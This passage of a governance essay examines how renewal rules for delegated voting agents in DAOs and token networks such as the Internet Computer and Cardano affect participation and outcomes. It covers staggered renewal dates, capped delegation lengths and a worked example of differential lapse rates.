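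A run of overrides can't replace a fixed date as the trigger for renewal. An owner who has changed four of the last ten votes does have good reason to correct the agent, but only attentive owners override votes, and one who hasn't opened a notice in two years would never trigger a renewal this way.

A post in *Periodic Followee Confirmation Follow-Up* suggested letting each holder choose how long a delegation should last, including indefinitely. This respects holders who have thought about it and want a permanent arrangement. But it would also let the least attentive holders opt out of the safeguard on their first day, and most people might accept whichever length the app had preselected. An upper limit of two or three years would still let holders choose a length but would prevent permanent delegation.

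Renewal dates should differ between owners. The Internet Computer started everyone's timer together, so all the inactive holders began losing voting power in the same month. DFINITY had chosen a gradual decline over a one-off reset partly because it feared that losing so many votes at once would make it impossible to pass an emergency fix. If each agent's renewal period instead started on the day its owner joined, only a small share would come up for renewal in any week, and nobody could time a proposal for just after a mass lapse.

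### Who drops out

A renewal rule can change a result even when every agent votes exactly as its member would. Suppose 4,800 members of a DAO would vote yes and 5,200 would vote no. If 80% of the yes side and 70% of the no side renew their agents, and everyone else abstains, yes wins by 3,840 to 3,640. With this split, the result reverses whenever the yes side's renewal rate is more than 1.083 times the no side's, so 80% against 73% would be enough.

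On the Internet Computer, people with small holdings had the least to gain from renewing, though the click takes the same effort whether it protects €5 of rewards or €5,000. One holder complained in *Periodic confirmation* about having to manage a small holding bought for a godson and meant to sit untouched for 20 years. If small holders lapsed more often, the rule shifted more power towards the wealthy than the totals show, but the forum's counts don't break the losses down by size of holding.

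In a system with one vote per person, the losses would depend on who has time, a stable address, a working phone and confidence with the software. If non-graduates, whose choices the models in Brazil predicted less accurately, also renewed less often, they would have fewer active agents, and those agents would vote wrongly more often.

Leaving every agent in place isn't neutral either. On Cardano, delegations don't expire and holders rarely change them, so people who stop paying attention continue to add to someone else's voting power. Which group gains depends on whether errors in unsupervised votes favour one side more than the absence of lapsed agents' votes does. An operator can measure both effects if it publishes renewal rates by group and keeps auditing the agents that missed their renewal.

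Where the rates differ, making renewal easier for the people who are dropping out would help more than sending everyone another reminder. The DAO could accept renewals by post or telephone, or ask members to renew when they log in for another reason. It could also phone a random sample of people whose agents had lapsed and ask how they would have voted on recent proposals. If their answers differed sharply from those of the members still voting, the DAO would have good reason to restore the lapsed agents on routine votes while it tried to reach their owners.
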